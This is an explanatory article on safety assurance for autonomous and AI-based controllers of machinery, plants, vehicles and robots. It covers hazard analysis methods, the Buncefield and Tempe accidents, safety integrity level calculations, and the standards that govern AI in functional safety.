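# Assuring autonomous controllers of physical machinery: safety requirements under limited knowledge and computation

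## What an autonomous controller does and what its assurance must show

An autonomous controller is software that reads sensors and commands machinery without a person approving each action. It can balance walking robots, steer vehicles, and run parts of power grids and chemical plants. A wrong command can injure people or cut off a town's electricity, so someone has to show beforehand that the controller will behave acceptably, and someone else usually has to accept the argument. Assurance is the resulting confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its stated conditions.

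Engineers have assured boilers, railway signals and refinery shutdown valves for decades, but a controller that learned its behaviour from data is harder to assure because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. It may also have only a few milliseconds to respond to a situation its designers never considered.

### The control loop

A tank filling with petrol is one of the simplest controlled machines. Petrol arrives through a pipeline, a gauge measures the level, and a valve closes when the level reaches a limit. In the terms of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency's handbook on computers that run physical equipment, the gauge is a sensor, the valve is an actuator, and the tank with its contents is the controlled process. The controller compares each measurement from the gauge with a target value, the set point, and sends the valve a command.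 The valve moves, the level responds, and the loop repeats with the next measurement.

The controller has only the gauge's reading of the level, which can be wrong. *Buncefield*, the account by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulators of major accident hazards, describes an accident caused by such an error at an English oil depot in December 2005. Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres, began taking in petrol at 18:50 on a Saturday. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and the control-room screen showed a constant level while the tank went on filling. The gauging system's three alarms could not sound because each compared its threshold with the frozen reading. Staff routinely relied on the alarms, so nobody stepped in. Petrol began spilling from the roof vents at 05:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 06:01. More than 40 people were injured, though nobody died,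 and the fire burned for five days.

At Buncefield, a human supervisor controlled the filling of the tank based on its level reading. Software in the supervisor's place would have received the same frozen reading. It would also have let the tank overflow, unless its designers had made it check the level against the flow in the pipeline.

### Control layers and the separate protection system

An industrial site runs many control loops and nests them, so that one loop's output becomes another's set point. Their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST. At the lowest level, a programmable logic controller (a small industrial computer) may run a single machine. In a refinery or power station, a distributed control system sends set points to a group of these local controllers. Operators of pipelines and electricity networks, which cover long distances, use supervisory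 control and data acquisition (SCADA). A control centre collects readings from remote stations, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends commands back. Some equipment must respond faster than that, such as the protective relays on the grid, which usually carry their own programming and can act without an instruction from the centre.

Engineers often describe these layers with a numbered scheme called the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries, sorts present and potential uses of AI by Purdue level.

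| Level | Typical equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens, SCADA, distributed control systems | Early warning of equipment faults |
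| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management, data archives | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computing | Language models and software agents for workflow and data analysis |

Hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system beside this hierarchy, a protection system with its own sensors, logic and actuators. Its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Designers often keep it wholly independent of the ordinary controls so that a fault in them cannot disable it, although NIST notes that some newer designs let the two systems communicate.

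Tank 912 had a protection device of this kind, a separate high-level switch set above the gauge's alarms, which should have shut the pipeline valves automatically. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the installers had left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering, and the switch was inoperable on the night. The stuck gauge did not cause the switch to fail, but being independent of the gauge did not ensure that the switch worked. A protection system therefore needs its own evidence, usually judged against a safety integrity level, which is one of four bands for the permitted likelihood of dangerous failure.

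### Rules, optimisation, learned control and foundation models

The tank's valve logic is rule-based control, in which an engineer writes down the conditions and responses. An assurer can read these rules line by line. Grid relays and plant shutdown systems work this way, as does much of the routine regulation of temperatures and flows, where a local controller computes each command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

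Optimisation-based control replaces the fixed rule with a search. At each step the controller looks for the best plan that satisfies its constraints, carries out the first part, and searches again with new measurements. Grid operators use optimisation to schedule generators, plants use it to follow a temperature profile, and vehicles use it to follow a path. The search can become too large for the computer. Khan (2026), in *Lazy gas, hot gas, and a thousand robots*, treats the routing of Amazon's warehouse robots as a problem of optimal transport, which means finding the most efficient way to turn one arrangement of things into another. At the scale of a fulfilment centre, the method uses an approximation that produces near-optimal routes.

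A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, published in January 2026, describes a humanoid robot whose balance depends on a neural network with 10 million parameters. The network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, and Figure trained it in simulation to track more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. Elsewhere, learned models mostly perform narrower tasks. Some plant controllers run small ones, as in the table, and CISA mentions vendors whose equipment includes models that predict changes in grid frequency. In vehicles, learned networks interpret camera images, and researchers have also trained them for emergency braking.

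Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data and used for many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that vehicles, drones and robots increasingly use them to interpret scenes and plan. Warehouse machines seem to be adopting them too. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) describes a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts. In Helix 02, a slow top layer interprets language and sets goals, a middle layer turns camera images and touch into joint positions 200 times a second, and the balance network issues motor commands 1,000 times a second.

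Official advice and commercial practice differ on whether learned models should control machinery. CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, and they place such models in the business layers, away from the machinery. Zheng and colleagues propose that foundation models assist the controller but not command the machine directly. The company Figure, by contrast, runs learned networks from camera pixels through to motor torque. Its demonstration, a four-minute dishwasher task made up of 61 actions, is impressive, but without failure rates it cannot establish whether the design is safe around people.

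One response to the disagreement is runtime assurance, in which simpler, verified parts check a complex controller during operation and override it when needed.

### Safety, reliability and security

Safety, reliability and security are often mentioned together, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence of another. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) defines a system as safe if it stays within a set of acceptable states, reliable if it keeps its guarantees with high probability despite random failures, and secure if it preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability against an adversary.

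The tank example shows how reliability, safety and security differ. A valve that keeps jamming shut is unreliable, but the tank will not overflow. A controller that always fills the tank to the wrong set point is reliable but unsafe. An intruder who raises the alarm thresholds breaches security first and safety later, perhaps after weeks. Most of this subject concerns functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. A strong wall around the tank contributes to safety, but not to functional safety.

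Stopping can itself be unsafe. NIST describes how the loss of a communications network could force a large generating unit off the grid, upset the balance of supply and demand, and cause a blackout that affects water treatment and fuel production. Security measures can also conflict with safety. For example, restarting a computer, which is routine in an office, is usually unacceptable for a controller running a continuous process. NIST's rule is that no security measure may impair safety.

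### Two bounds: knowledge and computation

Every controller works with incomplete knowledge. Its model of the machine is approximate, part of the machine's state is hidden from its sensors, and events occur that nobody planned for. It also works with incomplete computation, because each decision has a deadline and because memory, energy and communication links all run out. For the tank, both limits fit into one inequality:

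V_stop + ε + q·τ ≤ V_max

Here V_stop is the gauge reading at which the controller orders the valve shut, ε is the most the gauge can read below the true volume, and V_max is the tank's capacity. The fastest possible inflow is q, and τ is the longest delay between the reading reaching V_stop and the valve being fully closed. When the reading reaches V_stop, the tank holds at most V_stop + ε, and at most q·τ more can enter before the valve closes. If V_stop + ε + q·τ is no more than V_max, and the reading starts below V_stop, the tank cannot overflow. Both ε and q reflect limits on knowledge, while τ includes the time taken to measure, communicate, compute and move the valve.

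At Buncefield, more than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped in about 24 minutes, or roughly 10,000 litres a minute. At that rate, polling the gauge every 60 seconds can add 10,000 litres to q·τ, while polling every 5 seconds adds fewer than 900. Both amounts are small compared with the tank's 6 million litres. But the gauge had been frozen for 152 minutes when the petrol reached the vents. If the inflow was similar throughout, the reading was by then wrong by around 1.5 million litres, a quarter of the tank, so the frozen gauge did far more harm than the polling delay. A walking robot can tolerate much less delay. The balance network in Helix 02 has to produce a new command every millisecond.

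Unfamiliar surroundings are the form of limited knowledge that matters most for learned controllers. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure tested a later model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes that were new to it. The robots completed 56% of their household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds. A version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. A controller's performance can evidently depend heavily on how varied its training data is. Failing to make a bed harms nobody, so these rates measure competence and provide little evidence about danger.

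The assurer also has limited knowledge and computation. Testers cannot list every condition the machine will meet, and even if they could, they could not test every combination, since thirty conditions that are each either present or absent make over a billion combinations. Zheng and colleagues would rather prove properties of the parts and interfaces whose correct behaviour can be stated exactly than try to verify an entire foundation model, because such models are very large, partly random in their output and open-ended in what their inputs can mean. They add that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole machine behaves correctly, because information gets lost or altered on its way from sensor to model to plan to motor.

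### From a guarantee on a model to a guarantee in the world

The tank inequality is a proof about a model. Whether it protects a real tank depends on the gauge, the pipeline and the valve. Li and colleagues put that dependence into a formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, m is the model, x is the material used to design or check it, such as training data or calibration logs, and Ĝ is the guarantee proved about them. On the right, w is the real system, e is its environment, and G is the corresponding guarantee about the physical world. A stands for the assumptions, and u stands for m, x, w and e together, because an assumption ties the model and its data to the real system and its surroundings. The formula means that if the guarantee holds on the model and the assumptions are true, the corresponding guarantee holds in the world.

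For the tank, Ĝ is the proof that the modelled volume never exceeds V_max. The proof assumes that the gauge never reads low by more than ε, that inflow never exceeds q, that the valve always closes within τ, and that filling starts below the threshold. The frozen gauge would have violated the first assumption, but the algebra would still have been correct. When an assumption fails, the machine may still be safe, but the proof no longer gives any reason to think so. An assurer must therefore both prove the guarantee and show that the assumptions hold. The safety case, which is the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, must include evidence for both.

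Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and labelled each with one or more types. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee labels. Over half of the assumption labels (53.8%) concerned the model itself, such as its mathematical form or its fidelity to the real machine. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%, and they were rare even among the assumptions behind safety guarantees, where a missed obstacle or a stuck gauge would matter most.

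Papers that used neural networks also rarely stated any property of the network, such as a limit on how sharply its output can change when its input changes slightly, and tended to treat it as just another mathematical function. Many safety and robustness guarantees held only from particular starting states, so it is risky to apply them to a machine that starts in a different state. Papers also tended to express uncertainty as fixed worst-case bounds, so readers could not tell how likely a violation was. As an example of better practice, Li and colleagues single out a paper by Yang and Ozay, whose safety proof depends on a condition that an engineer can check on a running machine: a stated limit on how many measurements may go missing within any window of a given length.

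The survey is better evidence of how researchers write than of what companies deploy. It relies on hand-labelled papers, and it acknowledges that its broad modelling category may have absorbed assumptions about sensing and that page limits could explain some omissions. It also excluded research on real-time scheduling, security and human interaction. Timing accounted for only 2% of the guarantee labels, but without the scheduling research that figure cannot show whether engineers neglect the computational bound.

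For uncertainty they recommend a guarantee with two probabilities in it:

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability, over Ω, covers chance during operation, and the outer one, over D, covers chance in collecting the data. With α at 0.001 and δ at 0.05, a claim about the tank would be that the method used to gather the data has at least a 95% chance of producing a result under which at least 99.9% of fillings end without an overflow. This claim still assumes that future fillings resemble those in the data. Engineers call a departure from this assumption "distribution shift", and a new pipeline or a sticking gauge is enough to cause it.

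## Describing the operating domain, finding hazards and setting a failure target

The first task is to describe the conditions in which the controller should work, called its operating domain. Without this description, nobody can tell whether a new pipeline or a snowstorm breaks an assumption. The assurer then lists the harms to prevent, works out how the controller's commands could cause them, and sets a maximum acceptable rate for each. Any condition missed at this stage will probably be missing from the tests too.

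### The operating domain

In driving, engineers call the operating domain the operational design domain, or ODD. The term entered US federal policy in September 2016, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The policy asked developers to state the speeds, road types, geographic area and environmental conditions for which they had designed a system.

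The vehicle in Tempe belonged to Uber, which was testing its own driving software. Uber limited the tests to speeds up to 45 mph, to urban and rural roads other than highways, and to weather without heavy rain or snow, but set no limit on lighting. The software enforced the geographic limit by engaging only on routes Uber had already mapped, while the human operator had to judge the weather. A useful description therefore records who or what checks each limit while the machine is running. Uber's limits also didn't cover how other people behave on the road, which turned out to matter more than the weather.

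An industrial plant needs an equivalent description. The International Electrotechnical Commission's process-industry standard, IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), requires hazard assessors to consider start-up, shutdown, maintenance and upsets as well as normal running. It also requires designers of the protection system to identify the extremes of temperature, humidity, flooding, lightning and electrical interference that the system is likely to meet. For the petrol tank, the description would name the pipelines that may feed it and the fastest flow each can deliver. The value of q in the tank inequality comes from this description, so if a pipeline is left out, the proof may not apply to the real tank.

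### Losses, hazards and unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for tracing accidents back to the commands that could cause them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with losses, which are anything the people concerned are unwilling to lose, such as lives or a town's power supply. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Designers can control hazards, but losses also depend on conditions outside their control. Engineers at a nuclear power station, for example, cannot choose the wind direction, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material. At an oil depot, the loss is injury and the hazard is petrol escaping from the tank, whether or not the vapour then ignites.

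Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component in a hazard. For example, "gauge failure" would be a poor hazard to list because a tank can overflow for other reasons. They also suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards.

The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of which controllers send which commands and what feedback they receive. Each controller has a process model, its internal estimate of the machine's state. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four ways a command can be unsafe, and the analyst checks every command in the diagram against all four.

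| How the command is unsafe | Closing the tank's valve | Braking a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The level reaches the limit and no command follows | The vehicle does not brake for a person in the road |
| Given when it causes harm | The valve slams shut and a pressure surge bursts the pipe | The vehicle brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The valve starts to close when the tank is already full | Braking starts too late to stop in time |
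| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The valve reopens while the level is still high | The brakes release while the person is still in front |

Each entry becomes a requirement. The first one for the tank is that the controller shall order the valve shut by the time the reading reaches V_stop. The analyst then asks why the controller might break the requirement. The gauge may be stuck, which makes the process model wrong, or the controller may not receive the feedback it needs. A correct command can also fail to take effect, for instance because the valve has jammed.

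### HAZOP, STPA and accidents with nothing broken

Chemical plants have long used a different method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team that knows the plant goes through the drawings one pipe or vessel at a time. They combine guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, level and pressure to describe possible deviations. For each deviation, they record the causes, consequences and existing safeguards. "More level" in Tank 912 would have led a careful team to the stuck gauge and the alarms that relied on it.

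The two methods overlap, since a late command to close the valve is also a cause of "more level". But HAZOP starts from the physical process, whereas STPA starts from the commands and the information they are based on. This difference matters most when every part works as specified.

Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe, in 1999. Its software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected touchdown, but those sensors also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this signal, but it was left out of the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The software team had decided to start it early to even out the processor load, so it registered the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In *STPA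 Introduction*, Thomas (2024) analyses such a case as an unsafe command, "disable thruster" while the spacecraft is in the air, caused by a process model that has the spacecraft on the ground. No component had failed. Starting the software early was a sensible way to manage processor load, but it exposed a gap in the requirements.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident causes that older methods found, plus many more, at lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because they are leading proponents of the method, and some of the comparisons they cite come from workshops devoted to it. Finding more causes also doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents. Still, STPA suits AI controllers well, because the new risks lie mostly in the timing of commands and in wrong estimates of the machine's state.

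A plant that already runs HAZOPs has good reason to keep them for the process and add STPA for the controller. HAZOP can also be adapted to learned components. The 2023 survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* cites one such adaptation, *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*.

When a controller reconfigures itself during operation, the hazard analysis also needs to cover the software that makes the changes. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) found that nearly all earlier methods for such systems looked for hazards in the equipment under control and assumed that the adapting software always made its changes correctly. The paper extends STPA to cover this software and the changes it makes.

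### Known and unknown scenarios

Both methods depend on a team thinking of the right situation. The automotive standard ISO 21448 deals with the situations nobody has thought of. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and software faults and assumes that a vehicle working as intended is safe. ISO 21448 drops that assumption and covers harm caused by an incomplete specification or by inadequate sensors and algorithms. These weaknesses often stay harmless until a triggering condition, such as an uncommon road sign, exposes them. The draft that ISO (2021) circulated for comment explicitly includes machine learning.

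The published standard, ISO (2022), divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows of them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: keep confirming that the behaviour is safe | Area 2: improve the design or restrict the ODD, then test |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: harmless, though nobody has checked | Area 3: search for these scenarios and estimate the remaining risk |

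*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the automotive standards body ASAM, summarises the developer's aim as proving that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and showing that unknown unsafe ones are sufficiently unlikely. A developer can deal with a known unsafe scenario (Area 2) without improving the controller, for example by banning night driving. Unknown unsafe scenarios (Area 3) are harder to deal with because nobody can count them. The developer can only search for them and use the rate at which new hazards turn up to infer how many may remain.

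"Sufficiently unlikely" needs a definition, which the standard calls an acceptance criterion. ISO's draft gives the example of one accident in a set number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. The criterion can also be a comparison. For example, developers might accept an unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping system if it disturbs the car no more than a gust of side wind, which drivers already handle.

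### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's test vehicle, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing. The driving software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The NTSB reconstructed how the software classified her after that, mostly from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

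| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
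| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and the usual goal of objects in its class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Each time the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated the woman as a new object with no history of movement, even though the sensors had tracked her steadily across the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

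A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have let the car stop within its ordinary braking limits. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², with the deceleration building up at no more than 5 m/s³. Stopping from 44.6 mph within those limits takes about 42 metres. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact at 3.9 seconds and about 48 metres away at 2.6 seconds, but it had little more than 20 metres left when the software recognised the emergency at 1.2 seconds.

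Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed the software to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. At 43 mph a car travels about 19 metres in a second, which was most of the remaining distance. The operator got no alert when the suppression began. When it ended, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

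NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision had contributed. Relying on a person as the main emergency measure was a weak plan. In its guidance on plant control systems, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten, or one in 100 at best. Those figures are for people responding to alarms, and Uber's operator had no useful alarm.

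People at Uber knew about this scenario. Test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. But the path-prediction software did not account for the scenario, so under ISO 21448 it belonged in Area 2. The developer must either fix the behaviour or restrict the ODD for scenarios in that area, and Uber did neither before the crash.

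After the crash, Uber removed the braking suppression, kept each object's past positions when its classification changed, and added crossing mid-block to the possible goals of a pedestrian. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Simulating a crash that has already happened can confirm that the repair works, but it provides little evidence about hazards still in Area 3.

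### From a tolerable accident rate to a safety integrity level

After identifying a hazard, the team decides how rare the resulting accident must be. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe the usual scheme in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. It has an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable region, and a region between them where a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. The boundaries depend partly on national law.

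Suppose a plant's owner decides that a particular vessel may rupture at most 5 times in a million years of operation. The control system fails in a way that overpressurises the vessel once in ten years. A relief valve then opens and releases the pressure, but it fails on one demand in 100. Without further protection the rupture rate is

0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

which is 200 times too high. The plant needs an additional safety function, such as an automatic shutdown, and the most often it may fail when needed is

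0.000005 ÷ 0.001 = 0.005, or one demand in 200

IEC gives one set of safety integrity level (SIL) bands for functions that act on demand and another for functions that work continuously.

| SIL | Acting on demand: chance of failure when needed | Working continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
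| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

One failure in 200 demands falls in SIL 2. HSE sets the boundary between the columns at one demand a year. An emergency shutdown that acts once in ten years belongs in the first column, and a function that must limit a robot's speed all day belongs in the second.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a sticky deposit blocks both the relief valve and the shutdown system's pressure sensor on one demand in 1,000. That alone would cause 0.0001 ruptures per year, 20 times the target, however reliable each device is on its own. IEC requires designers to assess such common causes and gives plugging as an example.

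Carmakers use a different scale, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) of ISO 26262, which run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers choose the level by rating how severe the injury could be, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The last rating can lower the level much less in a car without a driver. ASILs do not convert directly to SILs, because a SIL is based on how much risk a function must remove, while an ASIL is based on a classification of the hazard.

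### The cap on an ordinary control system

The figure of one control failure in ten years comes from IEC 61511. Under this standard, assessors may not assume that an ordinary control system, one not built to the standard's safety requirements, has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. Most companies round this to one in ten. Anyone who claims a lower rate is claiming at least SIL 1 for the controller, and must design, test and maintain it to that level.

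Ed Marszal, a member of the committee behind the US version of the standard, says on the podcast of his consultancy, Kenexis, that the rule's figure is very pessimistic for conventional equipment, since it implies that a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous failures a year. He accepts it anyway because plants often change their ordinary control loops without the formal review that protection systems receive.

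A similar cap applies when the control system serves as a safeguard. In a fired heater, fuel burns around tubes of flowing liquid, and the tubes can burst if the flow stops. Many plants program the ordinary control system to turn the flame down to a minimum when the flow drops, which avoids a full shutdown. The current edition of the standard, as Kenexis quotes it, lets assessors credit this measure with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Marszal says the measure should get no credit if a fault in the same control loop caused the low flow.

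An AI controller in the ordinary control role falls under the same caps, which limit what the owner may claim but do not show that the controller performs that well. If an AI controller overpressurised the vessel once a year instead of once in ten, the shutdown function could fail on only one demand in 2,000, which is SIL 3. If it did so every month, the shutdown would count as a continuous function. Its permitted failure rate would be the tolerable rupture rate divided by the relief valve's 1 in 100, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, again SIL 3. Marszal's view that the cap is pessimistic comes from experience with conventional loops, and there is little comparable experience with learned controllers.

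This arrangement also makes it easier to use AI in a plant. The vessel can meet a target of 5 ruptures in a million years with a controller that fails once in ten years, because the relief valve and the shutdown provide most of the risk reduction. The owner does not have to prove that the neural network is extraordinarily reliable, but does have to show that it cannot disable those protections or push the process into a condition they were never sized for, such as a pressure rise too fast for the valve. Vehicles benefit less from this approach because they have no equivalent protection for a pedestrian whom the software has misclassified.

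### Whether a failure rate can describe software

Leveson and Thomas object to applying this arithmetic to software at all. A valve wears out unpredictably, so giving it a probability of failure makes sense. A programming error causes a failure every time its triggering conditions occur, rather than at random, and a backup computer running the same program fails too. Calculated rates can be badly wrong even for hardware. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose maker had predicted that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

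IEC accepts part of the objection, acknowledging in a note to its SIL tables that engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure (errors in specification or design) only qualitatively. It defends the numbers as an objective way to compare designs. In practice, engineers calculate rates for random hardware failures and guard against systematic failures through disciplined specification, review, testing and change control. HSE describes the same division. A higher SIL requires more rigorous software methods because engineers expect these methods to leave fewer errors, a reasonable but unproven assumption.

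Another, more direct reply to the objection is that even an entirely predictable program meets unpredictable situations, so the chance of it meeting a triggering condition in the next hour can still be meaningful. If a vehicle mishandles every pedestrian who crosses mid-block at night, its failure rate depends on how often people do that where it drives.

This reply seems right, and it lets engineers use the failure target for software. They can still use it to divide the permitted risk among the controller and its protections, and to determine how much testing a claim would need. But a rate defined this way applies to the software only in a particular operating domain. If Uber had measured a low rate on roads where pedestrians cross only at the lights, that rate would not have applied to the road in Tempe.

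## Finding the rules for machines, robots, plants and power grids

A plant's owner may set a failure target, such as 5 ruptures in a million years, but a legislature, regulator or customer can also impose one or demand a particular kind of evidence that the plant meets it. One country may have a detailed law for an AI controller that another covers only with a general duty to keep people safe. The assurer therefore needs to find out which rules bind the system before planning the proofs and tests.

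### Law, standards and guidance

A law binds the people it names, such as machine makers or grid operators. A consensus standard describes a method agreed by a committee of experts, and it is voluntary unless a law, licence or contract requires it. Guidance is advice, usually from a regulator or professional body. It can still matter after an accident, when investigators ask why the owner ignored it.

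Standards can acquire legal force. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, wrote IEEE 603, a standard for reactor protection systems, into its regulations by reference. EU product laws instead set broad requirements, and authorities presume that a product meets them if the manufacturer has followed a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has formally cited for this purpose. A manufacturer may choose another method but then has to show that it is good enough. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, is not harmonised, though according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) a manufacturer can still use it to support a declaration of conformity.

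In Britain, the enforcing authorities expect developers to show that their systems are safe. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a professional body for engineers, explains that developers of established technology usually do this by following recognised standards. If no suitable standard exists, they can argue from first principles. The IET finds no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with AI, and it warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law. A developer who puts a neural network in a shutdown system therefore has to make much of the argument that a standard would normally provide.

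The rules also depend on a company's role. The maker of a robot, the firm that installs it and the factory that uses it have different duties, and a certificate for the robot alone does not cover the finished installation. Vehicles and aircraft have their own approval systems.

### IEC 61508 and the role of the AI

IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers a safety function from hazard analysis to decommissioning. Several industries have their own versions, including IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery and ISO 26262 for cars. Engineers normally use their industry's version, or IEC 61508 if there isn't one.

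The current edition dates from 2010 and offers little guidance to developers of learned systems. One table lists the use of AI to correct software faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, though a developer can still justify the technique to the assessor. A greater difficulty is that the standard calls for developers to write a specification, write code that satisfies it and check the code against it, but nobody writes a complete specification for a network that learns from examples.

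In January 2024 the two international standards bodies published a report on this problem, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI. It covers three uses, which the pressure vessel from the previous section can illustrate:

- A network decides when to shut the vessel down, so the AI is inside the safety function.
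- A conventional shutdown system protects a vessel that an AI controller runs.
- Engineers use AI to design a conventional shutdown system.

TR 5469 divides these uses into six usage levels.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the pressure vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network triggers the shutdown |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without making those decisions | A network looks for wear in the shutdown's pressure sensor |
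| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can then decide automatically | A model writes the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without such decisions | A model suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller regulates the pressure |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A model forecasts energy use from a copy of the plant's data |

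The learned pressure controller is at level C even if it has no connection to the shutdown system, because if it overpressurises the vessel more often, the shutdown system needs a stricter target. To claim level D, the owner must show both that the two systems are electrically separate and that the controller cannot change how often the shutdown system has to act.

A second scale sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can build and review a class I system with existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not sufficient, but developers can identify additional methods that fill the gap. For class III, no adequate set of methods is known. ISO/IEC explain that compliance is easier to demonstrate when a known scientific relationship connects the inputs to the outputs, because the model can then be transparent and sufficiently complete. A model that calculates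 pressure from temperature and gas volume could meet that description, but a network that recognises people in camera images probably could not.

In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) apply the scheme to ships that take on compressed hydrogen. Their system estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread. The learned models take seconds, whereas a detailed physical simulation would take hours. Operators can use the forecast to act early, but a conventional emergency shutdown still closes the valves when the gas reaches its lower flammability limit. The designers place the AI at level D because the shutdown works regardless of the forecast.

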